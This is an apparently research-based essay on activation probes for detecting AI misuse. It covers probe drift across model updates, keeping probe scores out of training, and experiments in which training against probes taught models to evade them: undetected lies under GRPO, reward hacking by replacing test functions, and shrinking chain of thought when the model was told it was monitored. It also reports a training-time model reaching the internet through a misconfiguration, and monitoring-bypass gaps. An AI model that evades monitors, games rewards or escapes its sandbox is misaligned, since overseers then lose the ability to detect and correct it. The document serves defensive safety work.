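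OpenAI's probe-based system for catching unauthorised actions by its models already monitors training in this way. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system covers all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

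The response to such an alert determines how much of the probe's result reaches the model. Repairing the network removes the opportunity without teaching the model anything about the monitor. Penalising the flagged behaviour in later training would mean training the model on failures the probe found. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes both kinds of response in general terms. The company tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to investigate the causes of bad behaviour and to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The post doesn't specify whether probes produce those flags.

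### Safeguards a team can put in place

The simplest safeguard is to keep probe scores, and the logs of what the probe blocked, in a separate data store that training jobs have no permission to read. This prevents an engineer from accidentally adding a column of scores to a training set, but it doesn't stop a researcher from changing the data mix in response to scores seen on a dashboard.

Provenance labels cover data that has already moved by recording each training example's origin and every detector that influenced how it was selected or labeled. Anything made from the example inherits this record. Otherwise, a team could filter conversations by probe score, have a model rewrite them, and end up with synthetic data that has no record of the probe. The training job should reject any example whose provenance label is missing or lists the probe.

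Controls of this kind often fail for ordinary reasons. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. They found that between May and July, about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed. Two client-controlled settings could switch the monitoring off. OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the problems. In March, a METR researcher found that changing one environment variable at Anthropic made traffic much less likely to be monitored. A rule that keeps probe results out of training depends on similar infrastructure, so someone other than its builders should test it.

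A team can also keep a second probe that nobody optimises against, fitted to different examples and used only for occasional audits. For example, the probe with w = (4, 1) and b = −5 could be the second probe. Before training, both probes give the malware request a score of 8. After a penalty on the first probe moves the activation to (2.04, −0.28), the first probe scores the request 0 and the second scores it 2.88. The second probe still flags the request at a threshold of 0, and the gap between the scores gives the team a reason to investigate.

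The team also needs people to judge the model's answers, because comparing the two probes can mislead. Ordinary changes in the model can make the probes' results diverge without any obfuscation, and two similar probes can both miss harmful behaviour that remains. If the team keeps adjusting training until the second probe's results improve, it is optimising against that probe too and needs another.

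Some probe results influence training only through people's judgement, and the main safeguard against this is a log of every use of the results. It should record who saw which results, when, and what they decided afterwards. If the probe later starts missing harmful requests, the team can use the log to check whether its own choices could be the cause. It is better to record access to the scores automatically, because most of the tuning happens outside formal decisions.

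### Models that can change their own activations

Even if every route is closed, ordinary training might still give a model abilities that make probes less reliable. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can alter their own activations when asked to, using 25 open models from seven families, with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. As far as the researchers know, no developer had trained any of these models to do this.

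The researchers told each model to copy a neutral sentence exactly. In some trials they also told it to think about a concept, such as bread, while copying, and in others they told it not to. They used 50 sentences and 10 concepts, and discarded trials in which the copy wasn't close enough to the original. Since the output was nearly the same each time, differences in the activations came mainly from the added instruction.

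To measure a concept, the researchers found its direction in the activations by recording the activation when a model was about to talk about the concept and subtracting the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far the activations pointed in that direction while the model copied the sentence, much as a linear probe does.

The effect of telling a model to think about a concept varied widely between models. It raised the average signal by 14 standard deviations of the normal variation between sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.7 in GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. When told to think about the concept at one of four intensities, most models produced signals whose strengths were in roughly the right order. But no model could confine the change to a layer the researchers named, and control over timing was imprecise.

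The researchers combined six such measures into a score from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 0.54, and GPT-OSS 120B worst, at 0.06. Larger models didn't do consistently better, and newer models in most families did worse. But the scores of two Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

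The researchers then fitted a linear probe for each concept on separate text and tested the probes on nine models. They set the threshold to flag 1% of the copies made without an added instruction. The probes caught nearly every case in which the model was told to think about the concept, except in the two newest model designs. They caught between 5% and 21% of the cases in which the model was told to avoid thinking about it. Three more elaborate methods of reading activations also missed most of these cases.

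Much of what Kowalski and colleagues describe as evading the monitors has a simpler explanation. A model doesn't need the concept of bread to copy a sentence about a bus. If it is told not to think about bread, and its activations then look as they would if nobody had mentioned bread, the concept may be absent, in which case the probe should not flag it. In most models, the instruction returned the signal to about its normal level and pushed it little or no further.

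A model has to represent malware to write it, so evading a probe would require the model to hide that information while still using it. The copying task doesn't test this, and neither does a harder task in the same study. Gemma 3 27B could raise the signal for an unrelated concept while factoring polynomials, with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers didn't ask it to hide anything it needed for the algebra.

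The result still matters for simple probes because a user could put such an instruction in a jailbreak. The researchers point out that a monitor reading the conversation would detect it at once. In a cascade like Anthropic's, however, a successful instruction could keep the conversation from reaching the text classifier. A deployed probe does have the advantage that it can also read the activations for the user's instruction, whereas the probes in the study read only those for the copied sentence.

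It isn't clear how well the detection rates would carry over to a production probe. The researchers tested harmless, concrete concepts with probes they hadn't trained on evasive examples. They also note that a stricter threshold makes evasion easier. Anthropic's first stage flags a larger share of traffic than the 1% in the study, but the share it finally refuses is much smaller than 1%.

### Why an ability isn't a tendency

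In the benchmark, the researchers asked models to alter their activations. Some models could do this, but the results include no cases in which a model did it unasked. For a model to evade a misuse probe on its own initiative, something would have to lead it to help the user avoid detection, and it would have to change the right activations without spoiling the answer. Keeping the probe out of training removes one way a model could acquire a tendency to evade it.

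Evidence about written reasoning shows why a model's ability to control its reasoning and its tendency to misbehave need separate tests. OpenAI measured how well its models could change their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol. OpenAI says Astra's greater control doesn't mean it routinely deceives users.

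But the same tests give some reason for caution. When the testers told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less of it, even without an instruction to hide anything. When they told it to evade monitoring, its reasoning became even harder to monitor.

A safety team could run a similar test on activations. It would take a version of the protected model that answers harmful requests and compare the probe's scores when the model has and hasn't been told that a probe is reading its activations. The team wouldn't ask the model to hide anything, so if the scores fell while the answers stayed equally harmful, that would be evidence of a tendency to evade the probe unprompted. The team would also need a control condition that mentions an irrelevant piece of equipment, because any added text can shift the activations.

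### What developers have committed to

Kowalski and colleagues recommend that developers not train models against activation monitors, because such training might hide a model's ability to evade the monitors without removing it. Parts of the large developers' published statements come close to this recommendation, but none of the statements described here is a rule about misuse probes.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade. But OpenAI also modifies or pauses training runs in response to misalignment flags, so if probes contribute to those flags, their results can still affect training indirectly.

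Release decisions can create another route from probe results to training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates how well it can monitor a model during training, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If probe results count in such a review, they help determine which models go forward. This creates a small amount of selection pressure, but a company that refused to act on a bad result would have little reason to run the probe.

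Anthropic has made a more specific commitment about a different monitor, which searches training data for reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended. In its August 2026 risk report, as Diario TI describes it, the company states that it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The description doesn't identify the monitor as a probe. The wording may also allow the company to delete the data the monitor flags, as long as the monitor isn't part of the loss or reward.

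Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability methods to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape future models. Monitoring a training run is compatible with keeping probe results out of training as long as the results don't change the run, but a team that catches a model misbehaving will usually want to change something.

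Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on Google's Gemini probes, has argued in an essay for more research on using a model's internals in training. The essay is his own opinion and doesn't commit Google to anything. With no company rule to go on, outsiders can't assume that Google keeps its probe results out of training, or that it uses them there.

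## Refitting the probe when the model changes

Representation drift can make a probe inaccurate even if its results are never used in training. A probe's parameters fit the activations of one set of weights, so the team has to check the probe, and usually refit it, whenever the developer releases a new version of the model.

### Why a probe belongs to one set of weights

The entries of an activation have no fixed meaning. Each layer only has to produce numbers that the later layers can use. Suppose retraining reversed the sign of the first entry in every activation and adjusted the later layers to match. The model would give the same answers, but the activation for the harmful request would move from (3, 1) to (−3, 1). The old probe, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, would score it −10 instead of 8. A probe with w = (−3, 4) and the same b would score it 8 again.

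Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that separately trained models can differ in this way even when their activations have the same number of entries. If the new model's activations have a different number of entries, the old probe can't run on them.

Models that share a starting point usually differ less. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four open base models, which had been trained on general text but not yet on examples of following instructions. He then applied each probe unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe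 responds only to movement along w, so much of a rotation may not affect it.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A probe's AUROC can stay stable after a model update even though the system now raises the wrong number of alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the older model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through the newer model without changing the probe or the threshold. The table gives some of their results on WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts.

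| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
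| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. On another dataset, moving from Mistral's base model to its chat model raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed these changes. The update to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 is the most dangerous case because the detection rate halved while false positives almost disappeared, so users would have had less reason to complain.

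Eight of the ten increases came from training a base model to follow instructions, which a developer normally does before release. In the eight tests where both models already followed instructions, the false positive rate more than doubled in one, fell sharply in another and changed by less than a factor of two in the other six. The Llama update also changed the default system text placed before the user's prompt, so the weights may not account for the whole change.

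Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found larger losses in ranking. Duan froze probes trained on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, had little effect, with a median AUROC loss of at most about 0.006. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, had a median loss of 0.037. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA cases and ended below 0.70 in 14%. Probes for private information went wrong more often than probes for harmful requests. In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes lost 0.082 AUROC when they read the model's answers and 0.030 when they read prompts. Most of these studies test only prompts, so they may understate the problem for a probe like Anthropic's, which scores answers.

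Shire and Kim could not explain why their ranking losses were smaller than Duan's. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Duan tested six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106.

### How a small shift doubles the false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 0.65 is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags 1% of these requests. Now suppose a model update raises every score by 0.55, which moves the mean to −3.45. The same threshold is then only 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags 2%. For every million harmless requests, false alarms rise from 10,000 to 20,000.

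Suppose harmful requests have a mean score of 3 and the same standard deviation. The table compares this update with two others.

| Change in scores | False positive rate, old threshold | Detection, old threshold | Detection after resetting the threshold to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 88% | 88% |
| All rise by 0.55 | 2% | 93% | 88% |
| All fall by 0.55 | 0.5% | 82% | 88% |
| Standard deviation of both groups grows to 2.27 | 2% | 85% | 78% |

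Moving the threshold fully repairs the probe if all scores have moved by the same amount. If the scores have spread out, the harmful and harmless groups overlap more. Resetting the threshold can still restore the false positive rate, but the probe then misses more harmful cases.

Real model updates change both the mean and the spread of harmless scores. In 63 tests that Shire and Kim planned in advance, these two changes together accounted for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for the change in the mean alone.

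### What to do at each release

A team can prepare the probe for a new version of the model as follows:

1. Run a fixed test set through the old and new models and score both sets of activations with the old probe.
2. Compare the mean, the spread and the share above the threshold, separately for ordinary requests, hard negatives and each category of harm.
3. Reset the old probe's threshold to the target false positive rate, using harmless requests.
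4. Fit a new probe to the new model's activations and set its threshold in the same way.
5. Run the new model with both probes in shadow on copies of live traffic, and have people examine the cases on which the probes disagree before switching.

The team has to keep the text of the test set, because it needs new scores on the same text to compare with the old ones. If the probe scores answers, both models should process the same saved answers. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from different wording. The team can test the new model's own answers separately.

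Resetting the threshold works well for controlling false alarms, but it doesn't always restore detection. With 1,000 stored harmless prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests. After the update from Mistral's base model to its chat model, however, the probe with the reset threshold caught 62.6% of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%.

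The stored prompts must all be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Adjusting the threshold to keep the flagged share of live traffic constant is also risky. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5%, that method reduced detection to between 20% and 32%.

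As with any updated classifier, good results on recorded attacks aren't enough, so a refitted probe also needs new red-teaming.

Refitting takes little work if the team has kept its training examples. The labels describe the text, so they remain valid for the new model, and the team only has to record new activations. Refitting also tends to work. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes, the median change in AUROC was only 0.002. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the newer model did better on that model than the original probe did on the base model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes that detect whether statements are true also made fewer errors on later versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, however many labelled examples the researchers used.

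A team without labelled examples can try realignment, which means running the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe works on them. This repaired all 111 of the stale probes in Duan's test, but Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. A team that realigns a probe still has to reset its threshold. Shire and Kim applied a stricter test by measuring the false positive rate at the old threshold, and it was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of mapping and in 13 with a mapping that could only rotate or reflect the activations.

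Bakker and Louizos offer a probe that can be used even if the new model's activations have a different number of entries. It uses the angles between an activation and the activations for a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, rather than the activation itself. Reversing the sign of the first entry everywhere, as in the earlier example, would leave every angle unchanged. On two safety datasets, these probes averaged AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on the models they were trained on, and 0.864 and 0.836 on other models. Because of this drop, such a probe is better as a temporary measure than as a replacement for refitting. Transfer also sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model worked well.

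### Telling drift from obfuscation

If the old probe's scores on harmful requests fall, the team needs to know whether the activations drifted or training taught the model to evade the probe. The team can start with the refit test, which involves fitting a new probe to the new model's activations and testing it on cases that people or an unrelated classifier have labelled. The old probe shouldn't supply the labels, because the new one would learn to repeat its mistakes.

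If the new probe works, the information is still in the activations but has moved. In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which Duan interprets as drift rather than erasure. If the new probe fails, the information may be at another layer, may follow a pattern that a linear probe can't detect, or may be gone. A probe that reads the model's answers should also give lower scores if the new model has started refusing, so someone has to check the answers for refusals.

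Neither a successful nor a failed refit proves why the old probe stopped working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained against a frozen probe. The probe's scores fell for harmful and harmless answers alike until it stopped flagging the harmful ones, but a new probe could still tell the two groups apart. A refit can therefore succeed after training that defeats the old probe, just as it can after drift.

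A probe can also stop working for reasons unrelated to evasion. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe's performance dropped after researchers adapted the prompt, but padding of the same length lowered it too. That experiment changed the prompt, not the weights, but a new release often changes the system prompt as well.

The direction of the change is a clue to whether the model is obfuscating, because obfuscation should lower the scores of harmful requests. In ten of the eleven large changes that Shire and Kim found, the probe flagged more harmful prompts after the update. The exception, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, shows that a large drop can also happen without obfuscation. Mistral can't have trained against the probe, because Shire and Kim built it from models that Mistral had already released.

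The team can also check whether the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests moved more than unrelated directions. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from properties such as prompt length, and found that the reasoning models' training had rotated them about as much as the harmful-harmless direction. If that direction moved much more than the controls, the difference would be worth investigating, but ordinary safety training can cause this too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral on safety data and, in a separate run, on general instructions, without using a probe's results in either. The false positive rate missed its target by five to seven times as much (on a logarithmic scale) after the safety run as after the general one.

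The most direct test would be to repeat the training without any influence from the probe. If the scores fall by the same amount, the probe's influence wasn't needed to cause the drop. A full repeat may be too expensive, but a team could repeat only the last stage of fine-tuning. If it can't do that either, it has to rely on its records of how people used the probe's results.

### Models that customers fine-tune

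Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the developer keeps the probe and remains responsible for detecting misuse. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's refusals, which makes the probe more important.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had removed nearly all their refusals. Probes trained on the original models still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995. But at the old threshold, the probes classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts on four of the models gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so it isn't a reliable repair after this kind of fine-tuning.

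A probe needs checking even after a short fine-tuning job. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the false positive rate was furthest from its target after only 25 training steps, and closer after 100 or 400. Before each customer's model goes live, a provider could automatically run stored prompts through it to set the threshold. The provider should use its own prompts, because a customer could partly control a threshold based on their own traffic.

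A malicious customer might also try to train the model to evade the probe. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who knew the probe and controlled the update. For one of three targeted categories of harm, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering checks based on AUROC or the estimated false positive rate. A further check, on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, caught all three of those attempts. The researchers designed that check after the attack, and it works only if the attacker doesn't know the prompts. A customer who can only upload data would normally know less about the probe than this attacker did.

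A provider can also train one probe to work across many customers' models. Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The probe had to detect harmful requests to fine-tuned copies of the model, including requests in encoded text that ordinary filters can't read. The researchers trained it on activations from eight copies, four with ordinary fine-tuning and four with malicious. The table shows the range of accuracy across the tests in each group.

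| Test cases | Probe | Fine-tuned model judging the request | Separate language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on new data | 99.6–100% | 99.1–99.7% | 97.6–99.7% |
| Harmful requests, familiar encodings | 100% | 87.4–99.9% | 45.8–100% |
| Harmful requests, new encodings | 96.8–99.5% | 88.5–99.7% | 80.7–100% |

OpenAI's moderation filter caught almost none of the encoded requests. The probe was 99.5% accurate on an encoding from a family absent from its training data. Its lowest accuracy, 96.8%, was on a new variant of an encoding it had been trained on. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse on encoded requests, but adding a single family of encodings to its training data improved it greatly.

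These results don't show that the probe detects harm specifically. The tests included no harmless encoded requests to the maliciously fine-tuned models, so a probe that flagged all encoded text could have scored just as well on the encoded cases. Such requests would serve the same purpose as Kale and Vishwanath's matched negatives. Youstra and colleagues also didn't test the probe against customers who adapt their fine-tuning to evade it.

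## Deciding whether retraining may use probe results

After a misuse probe has run for some months, the team will have collected requests that got harmful help or nearly did. Retraining the model on them could teach it to refuse, so that fewer attacks have to be caught by the probe. But the retrained model could also keep giving harmful help that the probe no longer detects. This risk grows with how strongly the probe's results influence the model, and is greater when the probe's score is part of the reward or loss than when the team only uses it to choose between finished models.

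### Four ways to lower the flag rate

Suppose training rewards a model whenever the probe doesn't flag its response. The model could lower the flag rate on malware requests by refusing them, by giving harmless answers such as advice on defending a network, by writing malware disguised as something else, or by writing malware openly while representing the request with different activations.

For example, the original model might give harmful answers to 300 of 1,000 test requests, and the probe might flag 270 of those answers and miss 30. After retraining, the probe flags only 30. The retrained model may be giving 33 harmful answers, in which case the probe misses 3, a tenth as many as before. It may also still be giving 300, in which case the probe misses 270, nine times as many as before.

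The team needs two more measurements to tell these cases apart. People, or a classifier unrelated to the probe, have to judge whether the new answers are harmful. The team also has to run the new text through a saved copy of the original model and score that copy's activations.

| What the model learned | Harmful help? | Score when the original model reads the new text | Score on the retrained model |
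|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse | No | Low | Low |
| To answer harmlessly | No | Low | Low |
| To reword the harmful answer | Yes | Low | Low |
| To represent the request differently | Yes | High | Low |

A model could lower the flag rate by refusing harmless requests that resemble misuse, such as some from network administrators, so the team also has to count those refusals.

### Choosing between finished models

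A developer can train several candidate models, test each one and release the first that passes. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts a 2025 example by Matt MacDermott in which 10% of training runs produce a good model, and the test gives the right result for 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones. With these figures, testing raises the chance that the released model is good from 10% to 50%.

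Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are good, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 bad runs, 90 also pass. A passing run therefore has a 50% chance (90/180) of being good, and the developer needs about 5.6 runs (1,000/180) on average to get one pass.

The developer discards the rejected models, so no model is trained on the scores. But the released model may be one of the bad ones that passed, and repeating the same test won't reveal it. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would pass 81 of the 90 good models and 9 of the 90 bad ones, raising the probability that a passing model is good from 50% to 90%. The probe can still flag misuse in live traffic, but its low flag rate is no longer independent evidence that the released model is safe.

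The calculation treats training runs as independent, but runs that share a training method may all share its flaws. Selection also achieves little if good runs are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of runs are good and good runs pass twice as often as bad ones, a run that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good.

Training on the test removes the 50% guarantee because the test's error rates come from models that weren't trained to pass it. Penalizing failure changes a bad model until it passes, and the easiest change may leave it bad. In the worst case, all 1,000 runs pass but only 10% are good.

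Training might also make some of the bad models good. Suppose training makes every run pass and turns a share c of the 810 bad runs that would have failed the test into good models. The number of good models is then 100 + 810c, which exceeds 500 when c is above about 49%. Above that share, training on the test beats selection. It also needs one run instead of 5.6. But the test can't measure c, because every model now passes, so the developer needs other evidence to find out whether training fixed enough of the models.

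### Having people label what the probe flags

Flagged conversations are a good place to look for misuse. In the earlier example, 100 of a million exchanges were harmful, and the system refused 500 exchanges, including 95 of the harmful ones. A random sample of 500 would contain an average of 0.05 harmful exchanges. After reviewers read the refused exchanges, the team can train the model to refuse the requests that the reviewers judged harmful.

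Reviewers who label the flagged requests shouldn't see the probe's scores. Their labels remove the probe's false alarms from the retraining data, so the model doesn't learn to refuse requests that the probe flagged by mistake. But labeling can't add the harmful requests that the probe missed, so the model may still learn to refuse only the kinds of misuse that the probe already catches.

Retraining on probe results can make the probe look worse even if the activations haven't changed. Suppose the original model gives 1,000 harmful answers in a test and the probe catches 900. After retraining, the model refuses 800 of the requests behind those 900 answers and 40 of the other 100. The probe now catches 100 of the 160 remaining harmful answers, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 62.5%, even though the number of undetected harmful answers has fallen from 100 to 60. The probe is as reliable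 as before on any given request, but the remaining harmful answers are, on average, harder for it to detect.

To measure this, the team needs harmful requests found without the probe, such as new red-team attacks or cases from account investigations. A random sample of unflagged traffic would contain too few harmful exchanges, because in the example only 5 of the 999,500 exchanges that the system let through were harmful.

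*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests describing detected misbehaviour at several levels of generality, extracting a principle, and training the model on that principle. For misuse, a reviewer might not only label a disguised malware request but also explain why it is harmful, and the team could then write examples with other disguises. The essay argues that this is less likely to teach the model to hide misbehaviour than penalising each detected case, but it offers the method as an untested idea.

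### Letting the probe label the training data

Using the probe's labels directly saves reviewers time, but every misuse request the probe misses becomes an example of acceptable help. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when a detector influences labels, though for lying rather than misuse.

DolusChat is a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. A linear detector was trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 5% of the examples, then used to help label the rest.

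The simulated labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The paper's formula implies that they would prefer a detected lie to the truth about 12% of the time, although the text gives 5%.

Cundy and Gleave then compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is reinforcement learning, and the rewards here came from a second model trained on the labels. With GRPO, the model being trained can try new ways of lying and learn which ones get higher rewards.

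Models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of answers when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies, but became mostly honest when it caught more. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and their lying increased gradually as the detector got worse.

If the detector catches 70% of lies, the labellers' values make a randomly chosen lie worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, far less than a truthful answer. A model therefore gains by lying only if it can find lies that the detector misses, and exploration during GRPO let it search for them.

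The other important factor was a penalty for departing from the original model, which was mostly honest. GRPO maximises R − β × KL, where R is the reward and KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies if β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

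Under such a penalty, if one type of answer earns 1 point more than the others, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies its original odds by exp(1/β). An evasive answer that the original model gives once in 1,000 attempts would become 96% of answers at β = 0.1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 0.7% at β = 0.5. These values of β aren't comparable with the experiment's, because β's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

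With misuse, as with lying, a model that can explore will find a weak detector's mistakes if the rest of the reward favours them. In the experiment, the labellers preferred undetected lies. A team training refusals may have labellers who recognise harmful help, which would weaken the incentive to evade the detector. That incentive returns for disguised requests that labellers also mistake for useful work.

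The 70% figure doesn't carry over to misuse probes, because it depends on the dataset, the rewards and the penalty. It is still a reason for caution, since Google's selected probe caught only about 58% of adaptive attacks. Misuse is also harder to label than these lies, which directly contradict facts in the prompt.

After this kind of labelling, the old threshold can be especially misleading. One GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. But many of them scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

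### Rewarding text that a frozen copy reads

A team that wants to use the score as a reward can limit what the model can learn by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Changing the trained model's activations can't improve this score unless the text changes too. In the two-entry example, a malware answer whose activation was (3, 1) still scores 8 on the frozen copy, whatever activation the trained model now has. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this design for a model that writes training tasks, so that the reward depends on each task's text and not on the model's changing activations.

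This leaves three of the four ways to lower the flag rate, including rewording. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their models still learned to evade it through the text they wrote.

Two experiments had better results with frozen copies. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its own false claims, using probes to score each attempt. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from corrections, including the effect of inserting them while the model was still writing.

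The probes still worked on the trained model. When the researchers used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, success rates were about the same with the trained model's activations as with the original's. That test used one random seed, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might teach the model to evade the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both the probes' training examples and the final results, so a correction that Gemini wrongly accepted could count as a success. The approach is attractive because computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

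In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a frozen copy to remove padding, the reasoning a model writes after it could already give the correct answer. They gave flagged answers no reward and left them out of the update, so training didn't push directly against them. On a set of programming problems, the share of answers the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%.

They checked this result in several ways. GPT-4.1, which had no access to the probe's scores, rated 73% of the new answers as free of such padding, up from 49% with ordinary training. A new probe fitted to the trained model also found much less padding. In a blind comparison, however, a judge found the ordinary model's answer more padded in only 57% of pairs. The original probe still separated padded from unpadded answers perfectly, which is surprising because its AUROC on held-out examples had been 0.928. The researchers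 trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the result.

Both experiments had goals that usually fit with giving a good answer, since a model loses little by removing padding or a false claim. Misuse is a harder target when the rest of the reward favours a complete answer to a harmful request, because the model can disguise the answer to evade the probe and still earn that reward.

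A reward from a frozen copy also doesn't show whether the deployed probe still works on the new model's activations, so the team needs both the refit test and people to judge the answers.

### Rewarding the model's own activations

Using the trained model's own activations avoids running a second model but makes all four outcomes possible. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main experiment, the model wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the function that tested its programs. A probe trained on other kinds of data monitored the answers, and the model received a penalty when the probe flagged one.

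Most runs still learned to cheat. At first, the models found cheating answers that the probe would have missed even on the original model. After cheating became common, their activations also shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower on the trained model than on the original one. The probe's score entered only the reward, with no gradient through the probe, so a numerical penalty was enough to cause the shift.

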